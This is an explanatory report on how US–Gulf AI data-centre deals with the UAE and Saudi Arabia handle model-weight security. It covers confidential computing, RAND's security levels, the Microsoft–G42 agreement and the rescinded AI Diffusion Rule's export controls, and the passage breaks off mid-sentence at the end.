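# Weight-security provisions in Gulf AI campus deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

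## Model weights, AI chips and the parties to a data-centre deal

Since 2024, US technology companies have agreed to put large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with the backing of the Biden administration and then the Trump administration. The Gulf partners mostly provide land, energy and money, while the US companies provide chips, cloud software and, in some projects, their own AI models. Anyone who copies a model's files has the model, so running a US model on a campus abroad raises the question of how well the site protects those files, as well as who gets the chips.

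### What weights are and where they sit

A large AI model consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of its calculations, and a very long list of numbers used in them, called weights. Developers train the model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from the US research organisation RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged.

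Most of the investment in a model goes into training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs computing power for inference, which is cheap by comparison, and the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief also escapes any limits and monitoring the developer puts on its own service. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

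Running a model, or inference, requires full access to its weights as well as to the user's input, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the serving software moves the weights at start-up from the server's main memory into the fast memory of the AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs). They stay there for as long as the service runs, perhaps through millions of requests. A large model does not fit on one chip. NVIDIA's B200, a chip of its Blackwell generation, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), so operators spread a model over neighbouring chips that exchange results over very fast links. Because inference needs all the weights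 and the chips holding them are close together, a site that serves a model normally holds a full copy of it.

When someone in Riyadh queries a model running in Virginia, they receive text and the weights stay in Virginia. A Gulf campus could also hold many advanced chips but no frontier weights (the weights of the most capable models at a given time) if its tenants used the chips for other work.

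The files are large, though not by the standards of a data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the biggest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. Take one trillion, at one byte each:

- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.
- A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10 billion bits each second.
- 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

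This estimate assumes a link with no other traffic and no overhead. Two bytes per parameter would double the time, and the half-byte formats now in use would halve it. Link speed matters far more. At 10 megabits per second the same copy takes just over nine days, and at 1 megabit about three months, long enough for someone to notice. Some security designs rely on this delay. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a physical cap on the data that can leave the area where weights are stored, so that a thief who has beaten every other defence still cannot get the file out quickly. The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such caps, with some calling them very useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A network cap also cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

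### Diversion, remote rental and copying

A data centre abroad poses three risks to its US suppliers. Someone can ship the chips to a third country, with China the usual concern. A customer whom US rules bar from buying the chips can rent them over the internet without the hardware leaving the data centre. Someone can also copy the model weights.

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, written after four researchers visited the country in late 2024, treats remote access as a danger even where the hardware is secure, and hosting weights abroad as an added risk of theft. After President Trump's Gulf visit in May 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed the physical and cyber security conditions on the chips and the question of who could use the data centres remotely as separate unsettled points. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its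 Gulf AI Deals* lists misuse of the models alongside diversion and the theft of intellectual property. Misuse is a separate problem because the misuser may be an ordinary paying customer who has no access to the weights.

The US government's main instrument is the export licence, which is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, to send a controlled item to a named recipient, usually with conditions attached. US controls have mostly covered chips, so the best-developed checks are also for chips, which inspectors can count. A bipartisan bill described in a Washington Examiner opinion piece would also require companies to verify the approximate location of exported chips and notify the Commerce Department of any that went astray. BIS could then learn that a chip had left Abu Dhabi, but not who had logged in to a chip that stayed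 there or what had been sent out over the network.

Remote rental calls for know-your-customer checks, in which the cloud provider establishes who is renting computing power and for what purpose. If the provider does this well, a barred company has to use a front or go elsewhere. These checks do not stop a technician with an administrator's password, who can copy the weights without renting anything. Encrypting the weights may stop the technician, but it does not stop a smuggler who wants the chips or a barred customer who wants to train its own model.

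Some security measures help protect both chips and model weights. Guards who keep strangers out of the hall make it harder to steal a server or a disk, and good network records may expose a suspicious tenant as well as a large outgoing transfer. But this overlap is too limited to rely on. Even for weight theft alone, RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories and concludes that heavy spending against one category, such as malicious code, does not make up for a gap in another, such as physical access or bribery.

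### Encryption while a model is running

Encrypting a weight file on a disk or in transit across a network is routine, and RAND expects organisations with fairly modest security to do both. Encryption during use is harder because the chip normally has to do arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere. In an ordinary installation, Asad and Grunseid write, that includes the server's memory and the connections between chips, where the host's own software or a person with physical access can read them.

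Confidential computing makes the readable area much smaller. The processor sets aside a protected zone that even the machine's administrator cannot look into, and the hardware signs a record of the software inside it, a step known as attestation. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out for weights works like this:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and sends only the encrypted file to the site.
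2. When the service starts, the protected zone sends its signed record, with a fresh public key, to a key server.
3. The key server checks the record. If it matches the software that the owner approved, the server locks the decryption key with that public key and sends it back.
4. Only the protected zone can unlock the key, and it decrypts the weights inside its own walls.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the host can then run the service but cannot read the model. For a site abroad, this protection depends largely on where the key server is. If the server is in the model owner's account with the cloud company that runs the machines, an intruder who takes over that account can rewrite the access rules and obtain the key. The owner can instead run the server on its own premises, perhaps in another country, but must then secure both the server and the connection to it.

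The security features of AI chips have improved quickly. NVIDIA's Hopper chips did not encrypt traffic between GPUs. Blackwell chips do, for groups of up to eight GPUs (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). Eight Blackwell B200s together have roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the example fits inside a single protected group, but a model of several trillion parameters at the same precision does not. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a protected group of 72 GPUs, a full rack, for the later Vera Rubin generation.

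Lost speed used to be the main objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU server with and without it. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, standard software without the right settings lost 30 to 40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that found delays of around 10 to 20%, and write that most inference still runs without confidential computing. If the newer figures hold up outside a vendor's laboratory, the slowdown is a weak reason not to use it.

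Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection would hold against a determined host. While the model runs, its weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, protected by access rules. Jain and colleagues warn that hardware probing could still recover them. NVIDIA's white paper covers basic physical attacks, such as a device that intercepts data on the connectors, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Thiergart and colleagues count this limitation among the gaps between today's chips and the highest level of security. On NVIDIA's B300 systems, the host also keeps control of the software that manages the links between GPUs, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security review, calls the technology a major step forward but finds that its closed components make it hard to analyse.

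Confidential computing therefore looks strong against a curious administrator but weaker against a building owner with laboratory equipment and plenty of time. It also complicates know-your-customer checks, because the protection that hides a model from the operator also hides the tenant's work.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a site "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. RAND's 2024 report has a scale, now widely used, that rates security by attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

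| Level | Attackers a system can probably stop | Examples of measures that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's ordinary protection |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that resist copying, sweeps for hidden devices, an insider-threat programme |
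| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND based the scale on interviews with security specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It presents the levels as benchmarks, not a compliance regime, so a Gulf site's level has to be judged from evidence about that site.

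RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to correct formatting, add acknowledgments and add to an appendix. Later work has built on the scale without changing its five definitions. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of detailed SL5 requirements for a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed around an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the scheme to research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation.

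Most of the analysis of state attackers in RAND's 2024 report assumes a foreign government working in secret and from outside. RAND adds that protection will be significantly harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. Its list of attack methods includes armed break-in and military takeover.

### Who does what at a Gulf site

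The deals divide six roles among their parties. A landowner provides the site. A builder constructs the data halls and their power and cooling systems, an operator runs them, and a tenant uses the computing power. A guard controls the fence and the doors. Regulators, on the US side chiefly BIS, decide which chips the site may receive and on what terms.

"Operator" is the most confusing of these terms because one company can run the building while another runs the cloud service inside it. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the 2024 Microsoft arrangement this way, with Abu Dhabi's G42 owning and operating the data centre and Microsoft operating the cloud. Both could accurately be called the operator, but the cloud operator could reach the weights with administrator passwords, while the building operator could reach them through physical access to the machines. A builder has a different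 opportunity because it is on site before any defences are in place. The tenant may be the company that owns the model or a customer of that company, and its own weights are at stake only if it owns the model.

A few related companies fill most of the roles on the Emirati side. G42 is Abu Dhabi's AI group, and its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Core42 is G42's cloud business. Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security* (2026) describes it as a provider of sovereign cloud and AI, meaning services that keep data under national control. Khazna develops and leases data centres. CSIS reports that G42 owns 60% of Khazna and the state telecoms company e& owns the other 40%, though that split dates from 2021.

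MGX is an investor that G42, a state-backed AI council and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala announced in March 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun heads MGX too. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported in June 2026 that MGX's AI fund had raised nearly $50 billion and was investing it in OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres. MGX therefore has a stake in a company whose models the Gulf campuses might one day host. This is no evidence of wrongdoing, but vetting investors is among the measures RAND expects at SL4.

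Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, an AI company the kingdom launched in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Its plans range from data centres to its own language models, and the parties' roles differ by project. According to Chavez's October 2025 account, Amazon's cloud division would operate the cloud in one Saudi project, while Humain would own and operate the sites it fills with NVIDIA chips.

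## Microsoft and G42: the 2024 assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other core systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The investment came with a binding contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, in which the two companies made commitments on security, trade rules and the responsible use of AI. The US and UAE governments advised on the contract, but neither is a party to it, despite its name.

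Much of the push for the deal came from Washington. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a New York Times report from April 2024, traces the deal to 2023 White House meetings where national security aides asked technology executives how to deepen US ties with foreign firms that China was also courting. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reports that in June 2024 White House adviser Tarun Chhabra called the partnership a "positive development" because it pushed out the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

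### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." A senior G42 representative later told the CSIS researchers that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) also dates the break to that month. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) dates the sale to February 2024 and attributes it to US pressure.

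G42 also told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one representative admitted that a sizeable part had already lost much of its value. Albergotti (2024) reported in *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* that the purge of older data centres included Chinese parts that nobody had plugged in.

CSIS gave several reasons to doubt G42's break with China. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees, and CSIS calls this closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. Beijing has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, but it made no public complaint this time, and CSIS suggests that China and the UAE may have a quiet understanding. CSIS also points to e&, the state telecoms company with a stake in Khazna,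 which is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. In February 2024 e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient infrastructure, including data centres.

Huawei equipment near the servers in Abu Dhabi would matter much more to security than ByteDance shares, which have little bearing on who can enter a data hall. The evidence about the equipment is also better for G42. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove and discard it, though Microsoft is not an independent witness because it wanted the deal to succeed. G42 also hired an outside auditor, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried in July 2024, but some US officials thought the auditor's large fee amounted to a conflict of interest. Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever cut its ties with China entirely.

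Accounts differ on whether the contract required these steps. The New York Times reported that the agreement commits G42 to stop using Huawei telecoms equipment. Chavez describes both the removal and the share sales as voluntary decisions that went beyond the agreement. If the newspaper is right, a return to Huawei would breach the contract and expose G42 to penalties. Otherwise, Microsoft would need another way to prevent it, such as the conditions on US export licences.

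### What the agreement requires

Neither company has published the agreement. Its known terms come from press interviews and from Microsoft's summaries, the fullest of which appeared in November 2025. Reuters obtained the most detail, in May 2024 interviews with Smith and other Microsoft executives. Free Malaysia Today carries the Reuters report as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*.

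| Subject | Reported term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Both companies meet or exceed US standards for cyber and physical security | Microsoft |
| Export controls | G42 complies with US rules, including later changes to them | Free Malaysia Today |
| Customers | G42 checks who is using Microsoft's technology and bars Chinese firms from training AI models with it | Free Malaysia Today |
| Surveillance | G42 may not use the technology for surveillance | Deccan Herald |
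| Other governments | G42 needs permission before sharing its technologies with governments or militaries | Deccan Herald |
| Audit | Microsoft may audit how G42 uses the technology | Deccan Herald |
| Breach | Microsoft may impose financial penalties and enforce them by arbitration in London | Free Malaysia Today |

None of these terms deals specifically with model weights. Smith told Reuters that the companies still had to work out many details, including how to protect weights. In the April 2024 New York Times report, Raimondo said the deal did not authorize the transfer of AI models or GPUs. The contract appears to have set general duties and left weight protection to be settled later.

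A joint compliance committee meets every quarter and staff review progress every week, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). Microsoft adds that both governments support and oversee the work, but it doesn't explain how. Under a separate company policy, G42 does no business with anyone on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of parties under trade restrictions.

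Chavez concludes that the agreement seems to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. G42's projects with other suppliers fall outside it, as do some that use Microsoft technology but that Microsoft does not run. One apparent example of the latter is a government cloud for Abu Dhabi that Microsoft and Core42 announced in March 2025. The partnership has kept growing since then. Semafor reported in July 2026 that a G42 subsidiary was building AI agents that work with Microsoft's AI platform, for use in UAE government services.

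The customer rule is also open to interpretation. Microsoft's executives spoke to Reuters only of stopping Chinese firms from training models, while Chavez reads the customer checks as excluding Chinese entities altogether. Under the narrower reading, the rule would not stop a Chinese firm from renting chips to run an existing model.

Encryption may make it difficult to check what customers do. G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that Core42's software encrypts all data on its Azure-based cloud. A foreign government could demand the data under a law such as the US CLOUD Act, which covers data that US companies hold abroad, but could not read it. The UAE wants this protection for health records and other sensitive data. But encryption also leaves an auditor with only indirect signs of what customers are doing. Albergotti reported that G42 collects such signs at its sites, including swings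 in computing load that might suggest someone is building a very large model.

### Penalties and London arbitration

The penalty clause lets Microsoft avoid the UAE courts. Microsoft told Reuters that it can take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 breaks the agreement, and could then seize G42's assets in many countries. The companies have not disclosed the size of the penalties or what triggers them.

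Only Microsoft is known to have the right to bring a claim. It owns part of G42, sits on its board and sells it cloud services, so a large penalty would hurt Microsoft's own investment. A claim would also draw attention to a security failure in a partnership that Microsoft had vouched for. But Microsoft depends on the US government's goodwill for licences and contracts, which gives it a reason to enforce the agreement. Chhabra pointed to this motive in remarks that Bloomberg quoted in July 2024, saying that enforcement of such agreements would "vary by context" but might involve pressure from a US vendor that wanted to keep working with the US government.

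Once weights are stolen, a fine comes too late to help much. It may still deter G42 from carelessness or deliberate violations, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service, which would not have to pay it.

### The second phase and the "vault within a vault"

Smith told Reuters that the deal could move to a second phase involving the export of crucial AI components, including model weights, but he gave no firm timetable. The Commerce Department would have to approve the move, although no US regulation restricted the export of AI models at the time. Smith described the provisions for approval as "informal".

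"Export" could mean that Microsoft places weights on servers it runs in the UAE, or that it hands them to G42. The New York Times report suggests the latter, since it describes the second phase as one that could transfer some of Microsoft's AI technology to G42. Microsoft has since used its chips in the UAE to serve models from several US developers, which would ordinarily put weights in the country, but on machines Microsoft controls. Microsoft's November 2025 account of the partnership does not mention phases, so it is unclear whether the companies regard the second phase as begun, abandoned or superseded.

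Protecting the weights was the main technical problem. According to the Reuters report, weights could not yet be encrypted in use, and Smith estimated that promising approaches were at least a year away. For large models, this fits the hardware of the time, because NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) left the links between GPUs unencrypted.

Smith called one alternative a "vault within a vault". Microsoft would physically separate the parts of a data centre that house AI chips and weights and restrict who could enter them. This would suit a site where G42 owns the building and Microsoft runs the cloud, because a G42 electrician could work on the power supply without getting near a server that holds weights. The vault would not stop a Microsoft administrator with a valid password or an intruder who came in over the network.

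No public evidence shows that Microsoft built the vault. In July 2024 Bloomberg still described a restricted-access area as one possibility, and said that Microsoft had done this elsewhere. Other ideas under discussion were a kill switch on the chips and running the whole operation remotely from the United States. A CSIS team toured a Microsoft site in October 2024 and did not describe a vault. In October 2025 Chavez still listed it as something Microsoft had considered. Microsoft did not mention a vault in November 2025, when it credited its newest licences to "updated and stringent technology safeguards".

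Some reported features resemble a vault. Albergotti reports that the computing equipment in G42's data centres is physically separate from every other system, including cameras and cooling. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the servers through a badly secured thermostat, but it is not a locked inner room. Chavez writes of a Microsoft-operated "enclave" inside G42's facilities, which tells us who runs the cloud there but not whether physical barriers surround it. Microsoft would have good reason not to disclose a vault, so its silence is only weak evidence that none exists.

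The chips in Microsoft's latest licences may also have made a vault less necessary, because they belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which closed that gap. Microsoft did not say in its November 2025 account whether it uses confidential computing in the UAE.

### Objections in Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters in May 2024 that the executive branch had not yet given Congress a comprehensive briefing. He feared that the safeguards would not protect US technology from Chinese espionage. On 10 July, he and John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, pursued the matter in a letter to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

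The two chairmen accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology in the first phase, but wrote that the second would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails". They asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, to report on G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese military before any technology, services or research went to the company. They also called model weights and GPUs "coveted technologies" and asked for a framework to decide whether, when, how and with whom the United States should share them. The House Select Committee on the CCP likewise said the government should let the deal proceed only after Congress and the executive branch had vetted it.

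Some of the concern was about Microsoft itself. In spring 2024 a US cybersecurity review board sharply criticised the company over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained data from senior US officials. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security failures had added to official doubts about the G42 deal. This objection affects the whole arrangement because much of the protection depends on a trusted US company being in charge.

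Microsoft answered that it welcomed a debate on new rules for transferring AI technology, and that the contract already required G42 to follow US regulations as they changed. Smith expected the resulting controls to apply broadly, not only to Microsoft and G42. Chavez reports that, after pressure from Congress, Microsoft moved to leasing certain sensitive AI products to G42 instead of transferring them. Under a lease, Microsoft would normally keep ownership and could withdraw the products, but it is not public whether they included model weights.

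In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that while drafting the agreement it had consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties and both houses, and had adapted the text to their suggestions. This means that some people in Congress knew a good deal about the terms, but the public did not. It does not contradict McCaul, whose complaint to Reuters was about the executive branch.

### Microsoft's export licences

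Microsoft needed licences from BIS to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, and in the first half of 2024 the Biden administration slowed approvals for large shipments to the Gulf. In December, Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported that the government had approved a licence for a Microsoft-operated facility. One source dated the approval to September, two months after the letter from McCaul and Moolenaar.

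The licence is unpublished, but unnamed sources gave Axios some of its conditions. Microsoft must keep out people under US Treasury sanctions, anyone on BIS's Entity List of restricted parties, and personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The restrictions extend to people physically in China, the Chinese government and staff of any organisation headquartered there. Nobody may use the facility or its chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

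These licence conditions overlap with the companies' contract, but Microsoft is accountable for them to the US government. They would make it harder for a Chinese technician to enter the data hall or for a Chinese laboratory to train a model there. Neither the reported conditions nor the contract's known terms specify how to store or encrypt weights, though the full licence may.

Microsoft gives its chip totals as equivalents of the NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip. Biden-era licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in much newer GB300 chips, bringing the total to 81,900, nearly four times the earlier figure. The number of physical chips is smaller because one GB300 does the work of several A100s. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI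 chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press report, refers to more than 60,000 chips and so appears to treat A100 equivalents as physical chips.

Smith said that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE when it received the new licences. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), he predicted that other large US cloud companies would follow, and credited the approval partly to work on cyber and physical security. Microsoft has not explained how the "updated" safeguards differ from the 2024 conditions. US policy was not entirely consistent. In a television interview that aired the day before Microsoft announced the licences, President Trump said that the United States would let nobody else have the most advanced chips.

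### The visit to a 21-megawatt site

The most detailed outside account of security at one of these sites comes from a research trip in October 2024. A group of US technology and security scholars, including four from CSIS, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Microsoft and G42 executives told the group that three more centres, all for inference, were under construction for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100, with room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100 chips.

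CSIS staff arranged some of the meetings through their own contacts and others with help from the UAE embassy in Washington, which also suggested people to see. The group was free to decline these suggestions. The UAE government paid for travel and accommodation for some members, while RAND paid for its own staff. The authors state that the UAE did not fund the research or writing and had no say in the content. However, they were guests on a tour and depended on G42 and Microsoft for most of what they learned about the site's defences.

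G42 provided documents listing its controls. They covered ordinary policies on staff, cyber and campus security, as well as the duties attached to US export licences: inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and notifying BIS of any breach. G42 had also voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When checking customers, G42 paid particular attention to anyone training frontier models.

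The paper describes the claims as plausible and reports nothing that contradicted them, but says they could not be fully verified. The measures observed matched normal industry practice. The paper says that the effectiveness of such controls often depends on technical specifics, and that without much more detail it was impossible to tell whether G42's measures were a real improvement. Fences and locked doors are much easier to check on a tour than whether administrators share passwords or how quickly anyone would notice a large file leaving the network.

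Their larger doubt was whether the standard itself would hold against a full attack by a state such as China, since commercial data-centre security mostly guards against cybercrime and breaches of privacy. Citing RAND's work on model weights, they wrote that AI companies and cloud providers in the United States also fell well short of the security needed.

Raising the standard only at G42's sites would be expensive for the company. One of its executives told the authors that compliance costs were already driving customers to competitors with looser rules, and wanted Washington to apply the same requirements worldwide. The authors supported Microsoft-led projects in the UAE but advised caution about the country's wider AI plans. They wrote that if US officials considered the existing controls too weak, they should specify what else they wanted and at which sites.

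## US export controls on model weights themselves

When Brad Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that weights might one day go to the UAE, no US regulation restricted the export of AI models. BIS issued one, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In June 2026, while the rule was still in place but unenforced, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without using it, by directing the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them.

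### What control number 4E091 covered

BIS gives each type of controlled item a number on its Commerce Control List. The Diffusion Rule added 4E091 for model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry covered the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). 10,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about 116 days.

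In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it was controlling weights because it saw some risk of theft or diversion in every foreign destination, including allies with good export controls of their own. But it accepted that US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It aimed to let weights leave the country "only under stringent security conditions".

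The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) exempted any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are widely available. An export control cannot restrict access to a file that everyone already has. Under the exemption, a US company could post its best model online for anyone to download, but it needed authorisation to keep a private copy in Abu Dhabi.

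4E091 also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. As open models improved, the threshold would have risen above 10^26 operations, and the control would have covered only closed models more capable than the best open one. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt. But because the exemption depended on the number of training operations, a closed model that beat the best open one through more efficient training might also have been exempt.

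The rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules, according to the copy of its text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). If G42 had trained a large enough closed model in Abu Dhabi on NVIDIA chips, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to a third country. Fine-tuning or compressing a covered model did not exempt it.

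### Who could receive weights without a licence

The licence requirement applied worldwide, but the rule favoured the United States and 18 close partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. If the end user of the weights or its parent company was headquartered anywhere else, BIS would apply a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse the licence unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was among those partners, so G42 and Humain would both have faced that presumption.

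The rule created three new licence exceptions, which let a company export without applying for a licence if it meets set conditions. Two were for chip manufacturing and small yearly volumes of chips. Only the third, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered weights. It let companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners receive covered weights in most of the world, including the UAE, if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security requirements.

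For chips, the same exception required the recipient to be both located and headquartered in a listed country. A US company could therefore have sent its weights to its own site in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but would have needed one for the chips to run them on. Companies shipping large volumes of chips under the exception also had to send BIS a signed certificate from the recipient beforehand. The exception did not require this for weights, so BIS might not have known that a covered model had arrived in the Gulf.

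### The security requirements

BIS took the security requirements from its programme for "validated end users", which are data-centre companies vetted in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule split the programme into universal and national status. A company from the United States or a listed partner could apply for universal status, which covered sites in many countries. Other companies, such as G42, could apply for national status one country at a time, and only if their government had an arrangement with Washington.

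Three of the 19 paragraphs in the guidelines for validated end users also applied to any site that held covered weights under the licence exception, even if BIS had not validated its owner. Those paragraphs covered baseline security, AI-specific security and staff.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Standard | Meet the controls for FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services, plus nine named controls |
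| Outside check | An accredited assessor attests compliance every year, and BIS can see the result |
| Building | No windows in server areas; a constant guard patrol, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response |
| Tampering and seizure | Systems to detect and defeat tampering, and procedures to prevent seizure of the chips |
| Storage | Covered weights sit on dedicated devices that hold no other organisation's data |
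| Outgoing data | Review every interface that can reach the weights, and cap its output at what its function needs |
| Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access, and run an insider-threat programme |

The cap on outgoing data was the most specific protection for weights. Any interface whose permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months had to be narrow and well reviewed, such as a service that takes questions and returns answers. A one-terabyte model could be extracted in six months at about half a megabit per second, which is slower than almost any ordinary network connection. A chatbot would reach that rate with a little over 300 people receiving answers at once, assuming 50 tokens (word fragments) a second per person and four characters a token. In practice, nearly every connection to the weights would therefore have had to be purpose-built, and an administrator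 could not have kept a general file-transfer tool connected to the same storage.

The staff rules excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, such as China. Former employees of companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. An Emirati who had worked for the UAE's security services would not have been excluded on that ground. BIS designed the requirements mainly to guard against China and thieves in general. The procedures to prevent seizure of chips came closest to treating the host state as a possible threat.

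By 2024, G42 had voluntarily adopted controls from the NIST catalogue on which FedRAMP is based. The Diffusion Rule would have replaced such voluntary claims with an annual outside assessment. A compliant site could still have fallen short of RAND's SL4, because the rule did not mention confidential computing and let operators enforce the output cap in software, where an intruder with enough access might remove it.

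Companies that wanted validated status took on further duties:

- They had to remove Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and tell BIS about joint ventures with Chinese companies.
- Twice a year they had to account to BIS for their chips, and holders of national status also had to list their customers.
- They had to keep records for five years, admit BIS auditors and report any requirement they failed to meet.
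- Outside the listed countries they could not train a covered model, although they could fine-tune one using up to 25% of the operations in its original training.

BIS could punish a breach by withdrawing validated status or refusing licences, on top of the ordinary legal penalties. The rule did not restrict serving a model to customers over the internet or renting out chips for inference. It would have allowed a Gulf campus to run frontier models but not to create them.

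### Storing covered weights in Abu Dhabi

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and a US developer wanted to serve a new closed model from Abu Dhabi in early 2026. It would have had to:

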